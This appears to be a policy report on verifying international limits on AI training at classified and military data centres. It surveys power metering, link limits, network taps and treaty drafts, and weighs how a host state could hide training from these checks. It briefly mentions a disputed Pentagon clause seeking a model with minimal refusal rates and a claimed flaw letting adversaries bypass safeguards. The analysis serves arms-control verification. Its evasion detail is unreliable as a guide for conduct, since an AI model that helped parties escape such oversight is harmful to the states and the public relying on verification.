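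A dispute over OpenAI's work for the Pentagon shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish what a contract requires. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a document released as a final contract. OpenAI said the clause came from a draft it had rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but retracted this hours later. If journalists and a government lawyer could not quickly tell which version was in force, a foreign inspector could hardly check a host's claim that a secret contract forbade a visit.

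An AI agreement could require each government to keep its contracts compatible with inspection, and state that a contract is never a ground for refusing access. To refuse access, a government would then have to use whatever security exemption the agreement allowed, with its limits and conditions, instead of citing a classified contract that nobody else could read.

Cloud companies' data centres are more likely than developers' training halls to contain closed areas. For Impact Level 6, the Pentagon requires dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work, which the cloud company may own. A campus that serves ordinary customers could therefore also contain a classified enclave.

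### A campus with 2,000 classified chips

A hypothetical campus has 100,000 chips of the kind used in the first section's calculations, enough to complete a training run of about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The company sets aside 2,000 of them, or 2 per cent, for classified work.

In the first case, the company puts those chips in a walled hall with its own staff, network and power line. At eight chips per server, the hall holds 250 servers, which draw up to about 2.6 megawatts. Inspectors could examine the other 98,000 chips normally. From outside the wall, they could check that no data cable connected the hall to the rest of the campus, and they could meter the power line to see whether the hall drew much more than the declared servers need. More efficient chips could do more work on the same power, so inspectors would also want to monitor deliveries.

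The enclave alone would take more than 12 years to complete the same run, 50 times as long as the whole campus. In 90 days it could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to give an existing one some further training. It could also run 62 copies of a finished model if each copy needed 32 chips. A walled enclave is therefore compatible with a limit on large training runs, but not with a limit on military uses.

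If the company instead lets classified jobs run on any free chips, they still use 2 per cent of the campus's chips at any moment. But servers can keep traces of the data they process, so security officers would want to protect each server until staff had wiped it. If the jobs moved to a new set of 2,000 chips every day and nobody wiped the servers they had used, all 100,000 chips would have handled secret data within 50 days, and everyone with full access to the servers would need a clearance.

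| | Classified jobs in a walled hall | Classified jobs anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the host could claim to protect | 2,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| Power readings | Show the hall's maximum use | Cannot separate classified from commercial work |
| Job records | Complete for 98,000 chips | Gaps throughout |
| Time to repeat the 90-day run out of sight | More than 12 years | As little as 90 days, if the host calls every job classified |

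A numerical limit on classified jobs would restore some of the second inspection's value. Suppose the host agrees that classified jobs will never use more than 2 per cent of the servers. Inspectors pick 50 servers at random, and the host may refuse to show any that are running a classified job. An honest host would refuse one on average, and would refuse five or more only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If a prohibited run took up another 10 per cent of the servers and the host called it classified, the inspectors would expect six refusals and would get at least five about 73 per cent of the time. They could therefore treat a high number of refusals as evidence that the host has exceeded the limit. This works only if the inspectors can tell what the other servers are doing and the host cannot move jobs after the servers are chosen.

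Ordinary secrecy rules help inspectors by giving companies a reason to keep classified work separate from commercial work. A company that mixed the two would save the cost of a separate hall, but it would have to secure the whole campus and exclude foreign engineers from much of it. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out might still accept these burdens, or pay the company to accept them. An agreement could remove the incentive to mix the work by requiring all classified work to stay in declared halls of limited size. Data centres on military land raise further problems, which are covered in the discussion of a government AI project.

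### The June 2026 export directive

A government can also exclude foreigners from a commercial AI model without classifying anything. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States" and expressly included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI.

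Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The government cited national security and a disputed flaw that might let an adversary bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including American ones, to avoid the difficulties of complying with the order.

The suspension soon became a diplomatic matter because it cut off users in allied countries overnight. After a G7 summit in France that month, President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. By then, the company and the White House were working on a framework for judging how serious a flaw in an AI model is. RUSI's analysis was written at that stage and does not include the terms on which the directive ended.

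Most inspectors under an international agreement would be foreign nationals, so a similar order could stop much of their work. They could probably still count chips and read power meters, since neither gives access to a model, but they could not put test questions to the model, examine its weights or rerun part of its training. The order would apply even at a commercial data centre with no secure room or military customer, and it could take effect in a day.

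Ordinary American export rules cause a milder version of the same problem. Under these rules, letting a foreigner see controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The rules already contain an exception for international nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement would need an equivalent exception, in force before the first visit and protected against a sudden directive. Without it, export rules could be used to block an inspection, much as the President can use a statutory power to refuse a chemical inspection.

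### Outside evaluators and classified copies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Many of these evaluators could be American, so they might seem better placed than foreign inspectors to keep evaluating a model after it moves to a classified network.

Anthropic could not see its own model after deployment, so it could not have given an outside evaluator access to it. OpenAI may be able to offer more access, because it says its cleared staff stay involved and its safety software keeps running. Even so, an evaluator would need a personal clearance, an employer with a facility clearance, and the Pentagon's agreement that the work required access. The Pentagon made no promise to grant any of these, so it could refuse at any point.

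A cleared evaluator would also lose much of an outside evaluator's usefulness, because the findings could be secret and the evaluator could then report them only to people the government had approved. Such evaluations might still improve safety inside the Pentagon, but they would do little to reassure another country, which would have to trust an American tester who was forbidden to explain the results.

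Evaluators could do more before the model leaves the company. They could test the exact version the Pentagon was about to receive and keep a digital fingerprint of its weights, which a cleared official could later compare with the copy in use. Testing the public version would not be enough, because the Pentagon evidently wanted a model that behaved differently, whether or not OpenAI accepted the clause on refusals. Any later update would need a new test, and further training on classified data would produce a version the evaluators had never seen.

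The September promises may also deliver less than they suggest, even for commercial models. RUSI points out that developers, governments and evaluators have no shared definition of adequate access, and that evaluators will need more access as models become more capable. A developer could at least let its evaluators record each version it sends for classified use, with the date. Inspectors would then know which models they could no longer see, though the Pentagon might regard even the list as secret.

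## Checking an AI data centre without reading its secrets

Inspectors who are not allowed to examine a classified model may still be able to measure the chips it runs on. Researchers have proposed methods ranging from counting chips to re-running parts of a computing job, and several groups published experiments and designs in 2026. The methods that expose the least secret information are mostly the closest to being ready, but inspectors can also check the fewest things with them.

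### What inspectors need to establish

To check a limit on large training runs, inspectors need to know four things:

- where the AI chips are
- how many there are
- whether they have carried out a large training run
- whether the host has described its declared runs truthfully.

Each answer can also reveal something about military work to a rival. The location of a cluster gives an attacker a target, and the number of chips limits how many intercepted messages an agency can process in a day. Evidence of a training run shows that the state is building a model. Checking the description of a run means handling the training data, code and weights, the most sensitive things on the site.

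The table lists the main methods, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What the host provides | What inspectors learn | What else it could reveal | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras | Entry to the halls | Number of chips, and whether any leave | Capacity and staff movements | Usable now |
| Power measurement | Access to supply cables | Type and amount of work | When the site is busiest | Laboratory tests and simulations |
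| Limits on links | Control of cabling and switches | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | Rough size of the models in use | Mostly existing parts, limits untested |
| Network taps | A copy of all traffic, kept by the host | Whether traffic matches declared jobs | Volume and timing of traffic | Published design |
| Re-running samples | Weights, data and code, on a joint cluster | Whether a declared run is genuine | All of these, if the cluster leaks | Needs a joint cluster, still to be built |
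| Security features in chips | Chips with trusted features | A signed record of each job | Everything on the chip, if security fails | Early versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider physical inspection ready for immediate use. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggest copying the IAEA's cameras, which are designed to reveal tampering and which inspectors check on site. A military host could ask for the cameras to face the racks and loading doors instead of the desks.

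Inspectors can only count chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. It had looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden military cluster of 10,000 chips would be about 0.05 per cent of the world's stock.

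Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. A defence ministry could still keep a building's purpose secret, but the ministry's chip purchases would appear in the factory's records.

### Power measurement

A power meter can show what kind of work a cluster is doing without showing the content. In ordinary training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. A cluster serving a model to many users draws power less regularly because the mix of requests keeps changing.

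Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's supply could detect this rhythm. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute observations when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Of eight hiding strategies, only one worked well. It escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the hidden runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

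In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had given false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, a gap the simulations help fill. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so a monitoring network that ran it daily at 500 sites would get about 180 false alarms a year. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use, so other computing with a similar cycle would also set it off. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real building.

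Sensors closer to the chip give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They trained their detector on labelled examples, and such a detector may miss workloads disguised in ways its designers did not anticipate.

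In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model was tiny by frontier standards, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

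This approach suits a classified site because inspectors need only know that today's work resembles an earlier recording. But they also need to trust the recording. Leaving out some type of secret work would be noticed, because the alarm would sound whenever that work ran. But if the host runs prohibited training during the recording, the detector can learn to accept it and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggests testing the detector with known training work, which exposes some of these failures but not all. Inspectors would still need some other assurance about what the chips were doing during the recording.

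Power readings also reveal when a site is busy. A jump in power use at an intelligence agency could alert a rival to an operation. This is one of many cases in which pieces of harmless data reveal a secret when combined.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can also use power readings to check whether the declared jobs explain everything a cluster did. In one version, which Baker and colleagues describe, they count the hours that chips were active and compare the total with the hours that the declared jobs should have needed:

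chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak speed reached)

Suppose 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and the host declares jobs totalling 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the declared jobs account for about 174 million chip-hours. The other 42 million would be enough for an undeclared run of about 6 × 10^25 operations. But if the chips ran at only 32 per cent of their peak speed, the declared jobs would account for all the chip-hours and the host would be honest. Baker and colleagues suggest helping slow operators become more efficient, and checking whether the detailed pattern of power use fits the declared work.

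Secret work that does not involve AI makes it harder to account for how chips are used. A military cluster might use its chips for weapons simulations, and inspectors would see busy chips with no AI job to explain them. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, developing a separate check for it, or examining its code or data movements to confirm that it is not AI. Only moving the work would reveal nothing about it to inspectors. If the host refused all three options, an agreement could count the chips towards the capacity that the host may close to inspection.

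### A link limit for groups of 128 chips

Limiting the connections between chips prevents frontier training rather than detecting it. The host divides its chips into small groups, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group can run a model, but the groups cannot efficiently train a frontier model together.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out an example for groups of 128 chips, using published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The speeds below are for data entering or leaving one group.

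1. **Ordinary training: about 131 gigabytes a second.** Each group processes different data and then shares a correction for every weight. At two bytes per weight, the corrections take up about 812 gigabytes by the report's figure, and the groups exchange them every 6.2 seconds.
2. **Training adapted to slow links: about 13.1 megabytes a second.** Each group works alone for 100 steps before sharing, and compresses the corrections a hundredfold. It then sends about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds.
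3. **Running the model: about 85 kilobytes a second.** A group can read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token takes up 17 bits.

Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. This is enough to run the model but about 105 times too slow for the adapted training. An exchange that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours, and a 90-day run would take about 26 years. A group working alone would need about 190 years to complete the 90-day run described in this report's first section.

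Inspectors can check the limit without seeing the workload, because it applies to the cables whatever passes through them. They would count the chips in each group, check the cabling and the speed of the switches, and confirm that there were no other connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes cameras, cable inspections and tamper-resistant enclosures to stop anyone from rewiring the chips after inspectors leave.

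A link limit could work well for a classified hall that only runs finished models. A hall of 2,000 chips would form 15 full groups, and each group could run four copies of a model that needs 32 chips. Analysts could keep using the models on secret documents while inspectors checked the cables. Inspectors could roughly estimate the size of the models from the group size.

Scher and Thiergart call the figures illustrative. They extrapolated from a 16-chip system to get the speed for running a model. Images or video may need faster links than text. They calculated the limit for only one way of dividing up training, and other ways may send less data between groups. They also focus on the first, largest stage of training, and say an agreement may eventually need to cover later stages and inference.

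Better training methods are probably the greatest threat to the limit. Another hundredfold reduction in traffic would bring the adapted training down to 131 kilobytes a second, almost within the limit. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit, since Scher and Thiergart expect that a host could compress text to less than one bit per token, and running the model would then need less than about 5 kilobytes a second. An agreement would need a procedure for changing the limit every year or so.

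The limit would also make loading a new model very slow. At 125 kilobytes a second, Llama would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that restores the fast connection occasionally, for example every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to control that switch or watch it closely, since the fast connection could also carry training traffic. A military host might refuse, because it could need to replace a faulty model during a crisis.

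### Network taps and joint clusters

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that uses taps without giving inspectors the data:

1. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
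2. Inspectors receive the hashes and the times, while the host keeps the data.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the host sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data fit both the hashes and the declared jobs. Inspectors see only the result.

If the host had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus parts.

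The design aims to stop the results of hidden work from leaving through the cables, not to stop the work. It assumes someone is watching the building, since a person could carry the results out on a drive. On a military base, the taps would have to surround the cluster itself, because analysts may use the model from the next room. Taps between individual chips would show more, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to require redesigned hardware.

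The host would also have to keep its secret requests and answers for as long as the agreement required. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would cost about 0.01 per cent or less of what it costs to run the model. A military host would worry more about having a searchable archive of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the data, keeping it on the host's territory and deleting it after a few days. Early deletion would limit how far back inspectors could check.

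Inspectors can test whether a declared run is genuine by repeating small parts of it. The host hands over the code, the data and copies of the weights saved during the run. A cluster that both sides trust then re-runs random segments and compares the results. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side provide and secure the chips, while the host controls what information leaves the room. The arrangement resembles a nuclear information barrier, but the computer is far too complex to check part by part.

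Scher and Thiergart call this shared infrastructure "a tall order". The comparison is also imperfect because rounding can make two runs of the same computation differ slightly, and a dishonest host might prepare records that pass even if it did not do the run as described. Baker and colleagues propose further tests for such records but consider the problem unsolved.

A government would be very reluctant to put intelligence reports into a joint cluster. But it might use them only to train a copy of a finished commercial model, as the Pentagon reportedly plans to. The joint cluster could then check the company's original training run and leave out the classified stage, provided that another method, such as a link limit, kept that stage small.

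### Security features in chips

AI chips could keep records of their own work. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved basic software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job. With confidential computing, two parties can run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test an AI model's safety in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

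Checking a willing company is an easier test than checking a hostile state. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar security features, and the manufacturer usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion, and Epoch counts about five times that many chips worldwide. Rivals would also distrust each other's suppliers. A Chinese military host would have to accept security features from an American chip designer, or American inspectors would have to trust certificates from a Chinese chip.

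Chips already report readings such as power use to their operators. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used these readings to look for hidden training without slowing the chips. Its data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. But the operator controls the equipment that produces the readings, so they are weaker evidence against a state than readings from the inspectors' own meter.

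### RAND's six layers at a classified site

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with evidence from people to form six layers of verification. They intend each layer to verify an agreement by itself, so that several together can catch what one misses. Because a cheat will exploit whatever the inspectors check worst, a complete layer has to confirm four things: that the host describes its declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden.

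A classified site would weaken every layer, though not equally:

- **Security features in chips** would give inspectors the fullest record, which is why a military host would fear them most. Some versions could also disable the chips, and no armed force would want a rival to have that power.
- **Network taps** would work if the host agreed to store its traffic and send samples to a joint cluster. Without the samples, inspectors would have a list of hashes that they could not interpret.
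- **Sensors such as power meters** are probably the easiest layer for a host to accept. But this layer also depends on re-running samples. A host that allowed only the meters would show how hard the chips had worked, but not whether its description of the work was true.
- **Whistleblower programmes** need staff who know about a violation and are free to report it. Classified projects restrict both.
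- **Interviews** can expose a lie when different people's answers conflict. At a classified site, honest and dishonest staff can both reply that the answer is secret.
- **National intelligence** does not need the host's permission, so a closed gate affects it least. But armed forces guard their networks well, and a government that learns of a violation may be unable to prove it without exposing its source.

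### Secrecy law and AI whistleblowers

Large AI projects employ many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the staff who build and maintain data centres. A military project could be much smaller, divide the work so that few people see all of it, and hire only people vetted by the security services. Automation may reduce the number of staff further.

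Staff at a classified site may also commit a crime by talking to an inspector. American law forbids government employees to give classified information to a representative of a foreign government without permission, and the Espionage Act can also apply to contractors. American whistleblower procedures let intelligence staff report to internal watchdogs called inspectors general and to committees of Congress, but not to foreign inspectors. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public interest defence, and China widened its state secrets law in 2024.

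New domestic protections might not help foreign inspectors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges Congress to protect AI whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents. Such a law could help an American engineer warn American officials, but a foreign inspector would need separate permission to hear the same warning.

An AI agreement could require each government to let its staff answer a short list of agreed questions. One question might be whether the employee knew of any large training run missing from the host's declaration. A yes or no answer would reveal little else. The permission should be in a statute, because a government could withdraw an executive order before an awkward interview. The statute would also need to protect employees' security clearances, since losing a clearance can end a career without any prosecution.

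Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host could not tell who had reported something. Employees could check the parts of the host's declaration that concerned their own work. To hide a false declaration, the host would then have to keep everyone who could recognise it as false silent, which is harder than rehearsing a few interviews. A military host might reasonably object that the inspectors could use the same meetings to recruit spies.

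### How soon states could use these methods

Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years, but not today. They suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, to reduce how much inspectors could see by accident.

Features built into chips would probably take longest to put in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then about four more years until enough chips have them. It finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for specialists to try to defeat each method. A pilot at a commercial data centre would be a sensible start because it would expose no military secrets.

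Until better methods are ready, an agreement could require a host to switch off any chips it cannot show to be in lawful use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes such a rule, under which inspectors or approved devices would check that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because a single point can control a building's power. Inspectors can verify that a chip is off without learning any secrets, but an armed force that depends on its classified cluster would probably rather leave the agreement than switch the cluster off.

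## How proposed AI agreements treat military computing

Inspectors can use these methods at a military site only if the agreement covers it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by MIRI researchers, covers both military and civilian clusters, with lighter inspection of sensitive sites. Other proposals leave open whether they would cover military clusters. A military exemption matters more when the limit on training is lower, because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. An exempt military cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a larger training run than GPT-4's in 90 days, and a few hundred exempt chips would be enough to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft.

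### Military clusters in MIRI's draft

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. To make this verifiable, each country must put every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. The rule depends on size, so it covers military and secret clusters too. Within 120 days, the government must list each cluster's location, chip types and quantities, then update the list at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, except in an emergency involving safety or security. A government at war could use that exception to disperse its clusters, but it would have to report the move as soon as practicable, and the agreement's technical body would check where the chips had gone.

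Under Article VII of the draft, governments accept continuous on-site verification at declared facilities, using methods that vary with each site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". More sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. The commentary notes that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their large computers have nothing to do with AI. It also acknowledges that other countries may find the different treatment unfair. The draft sets no minimum for all sites, so a host and the technical body could argue indefinitely about whether a few cameras were enough.

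This lighter treatment would help a military that only runs finished models more than one that trains them. Under Article IV, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The host must also give the technical body supervised access to all training code and data. If the Pentagon wanted to train a model further on intelligence reports, using 5 × 10^22 operations, a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run, and the technical body's staff could ask to see the reports. The commentary mentions classified data only as something staff must not disclose. The draft does not explain how reduced access under Article VII would fit with these requirements.

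The technical body may allow larger runs for activities its director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A defence ministry could ask for such a carve-out, but either the United States or China could veto one for the other's armed forces.

The draft also forbids governments from prosecuting people who report violations in good faith, including public officials and contractors. It makes no exception for classified work, so the United States would have to change its secrecy laws before joining. The commentary argues that whistleblowers are needed partly because states may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities.

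The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the text. Under Article VII of this version, an international agency carries out the monitoring, whereas the MIRI draft relies more on member states' own inspectors. The website version also varies the methods by national security sensitivity, but it has no provision for reduced physical access. A defence ministry might prefer an international inspector to one from a rival state, but under this version it would have weaker grounds for keeping that inspector out of a room.

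The two versions contradict each other on whether other agreements might treat data centres as military sites or forbid doing so. According to the website's commentary, other treaties might "proscribe treating AI datacenters as military facilities", while the MIRI draft suggests that other agreements might choose to treat them that way. Both give the reason that data centres could pose grave security threats, which fits the MIRI wording better, so "proscribe" may be a slip for "prescribe". In both versions the remark follows a discussion of whether data centres should be away from cities, so it probably concerns physical danger more than inspection. Calling a cluster military would not exempt it under either text.

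### What follows a refusal

In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement and must approve any challenge inspection. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. The draft does not exclude the accused country from the vote, so either country could block an inspection of its own bases. The draft's commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model, but under that convention the accused country has no vote and inspections go ahead by default. Russia, Britain and France would have no veto unless they joined the Council, though a friendly member could veto an inspection on their behalf.

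Once the Council approves an inspection, the procedure is stricter than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must open the site within 24 hours, whereas the convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. In the meantime, officials from another country may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would make it harder to remove a model physically, but not to send it over a network. Each country can receive up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

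Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to switch off chips whose use the body cannot verify, so either could probably keep its own military cluster running. The draft also has a dispute procedure that gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The Council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. The Council needs consensus to act, so it could not take any of these steps against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

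Article XII lets any member act alone, without the Council's prior approval, on "credible evidence" of prohibited development, using cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. A government should normally try sanctions and other measures first, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The draft's definitions broaden this power by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a secret run to train a military logistics model could qualify. The draft does not list refusing an inspection as evidence, but an already suspicious rival would probably take a refusal as confirmation.

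A dispute between the two largest AI powers could therefore go from a blocked inspection to unilateral sanctions or force, with no collective step in between. The commentary cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent also counts against the clause, because the IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since the strikes.

A country that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters. An armed force that relied on AI would be very unlikely to comply. The drafters expect some of these difficulties and describe the text as an illustration, with the actual terms left for governments to negotiate.

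### An international AI agency and other proposals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much lighter arrangement. An International AI Agency would first harmonise national rules, then monitor compliance remotely, and try out data centre inspections only in the last of five phases. The inspections would cover only the largest clusters, and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Cryptographic checks could show whether a chip was in use without revealing what it was computing.

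Belfield's outline of the agency has no separate rule for military clusters. Under the IAEA's founding statute, its assistance must not "further any military purpose". Belfield adapts that mandate for AI but replaces the military clause with a duty to prevent unsafe or insecure development. The agency's mandate would therefore not exclude military projects, as a purely civilian one might. The size rule could still exclude them in practice, because a 10,000-chip military cluster would be small compared with the largest commercial ones.

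Under a companion agreement, a state that did not comply would lose access to the newest AI chips. This could be a strong penalty for an importer, since chips go out of date within a few years. It would put much less pressure on the United States, which has Nvidia and whose allies make most of the chipmaking equipment. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency might reassure members about each other's companies, but it would not help the United States and China check each other's military clusters.

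| | MIRI's draft | Belfield's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Are military clusters covered? | Yes, above the capacity of 16 H100 chips | No separate rule; inspections only of the largest clusters |
| Who inspects? | Member states' inspectors, coordinated by a technical body | The agency's auditors |
| What may the host withhold? | Some physical access at sensitive sites, on terms still to be agreed | What the chips are computing, if remote checks work |
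| What follows a refusal? | Switching off chips, sanctions or force, subject partly to vetoes | Loss of access to the newest chips |

Two proposals from autumn 2026 are more general. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Panda and McKeon offer principles from nuclear verification and propose an exchange between verification experts. They note that checks between states have ranged from very intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 missile treaty, to entirely remote monitoring, as with the network for detecting nuclear tests. Negotiators would thus have precedents for both intrusive and remote checks on a military cluster.

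Harack and colleagues distinguish data centres from mobile devices such as weapons, and under that distinction a military data centre would be among the technically easier cases. Governments have given little sign of what they would accept, and the reported announcements about the official US–Chinese AI dialogue provide for no inspections.

### How large an exemption can be

Suppose an agreement exempts one military cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is almost exactly that of an H100. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the total is:

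10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about one and a half times the 2 × 10^25 operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about one-sixteenth of the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. At nearly 13 megawatts, the cluster would probably be large enough for a rival's satellites to find.

The same cluster would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. MIRI's table gives 1.2 days because MIRI assumes that the chips use a faster, less precise number format and run at 50 per cent of their peak speed.

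An exemption defeats a limit when the exempt chips can reach that limit in a reasonable time. The next table shows how many chips that takes under the slower assumptions, and how many copies of a finished model those chips could run if each copy needed 32 chips, as in the earlier example of a classified hall.

| Limit on one run (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Copies those chips could run | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
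|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, MIRI's limit on further training | 32 | 1 | 8 |
| 10^24, MIRI's limit on new training | 320 | 10 | 79 |
| 10^26, a common threshold for extra domestic scrutiny | 32,000 | 1,000 | 7,900 |

In 90 days, the chips that run a single copy of a model could do enough further training to exceed the lowest limit. They might not have enough memory for every training method, since training usually needs more memory than running a model. Even so, any army with enough unmonitored chips to be useful could break that limit.

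As algorithms improve, an exempt cluster can train more capable models with the same computing capacity. According to MIRI's commentary, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, the exempt cluster's 90-day run would be equivalent to about 9 × 10^25 operations with today's algorithms after one year and 2.8 × 10^26 after two. After about two and a half years, it could produce a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today. Faster chips would shorten that time further if the exemption limited the number of chips instead of computing capacity.

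Comparing the exempt cluster only with GPT-4 understates what it could do. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh of GPT-4's total, and MIRI's commentary describes V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025. The cluster could do ten such training runs in 90 days.

The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. According to one estimate in the commentary, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed sevenfold on its own. MIRI's draft would also ban research into more efficient training, which might slow the trend. But a closed military cluster would be a good place to test forbidden methods, since such research may need only a few people.

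The danger from an exempt cluster also depends on whether other developers are restricted. Belfield thought in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was possible by 2030, more than 6,000 times what the exempt cluster of 10,000 chips could do in 90 days. The cluster would soon fall far behind in an unrestricted race, but it could eventually give its owner the best model in the world if an agreement stopped everyone else from advancing.

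### Full exemption

The best argument for exempting military clusters completely is that governments might sign an agreement that does not require their armed forces to reveal anything to rivals. The agreement would still cover the commercial data centres where companies train their models. This could be a reasonable start if governments worry more about careless companies than about each other's armies. The exemption would also follow the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which leaves out national defence.

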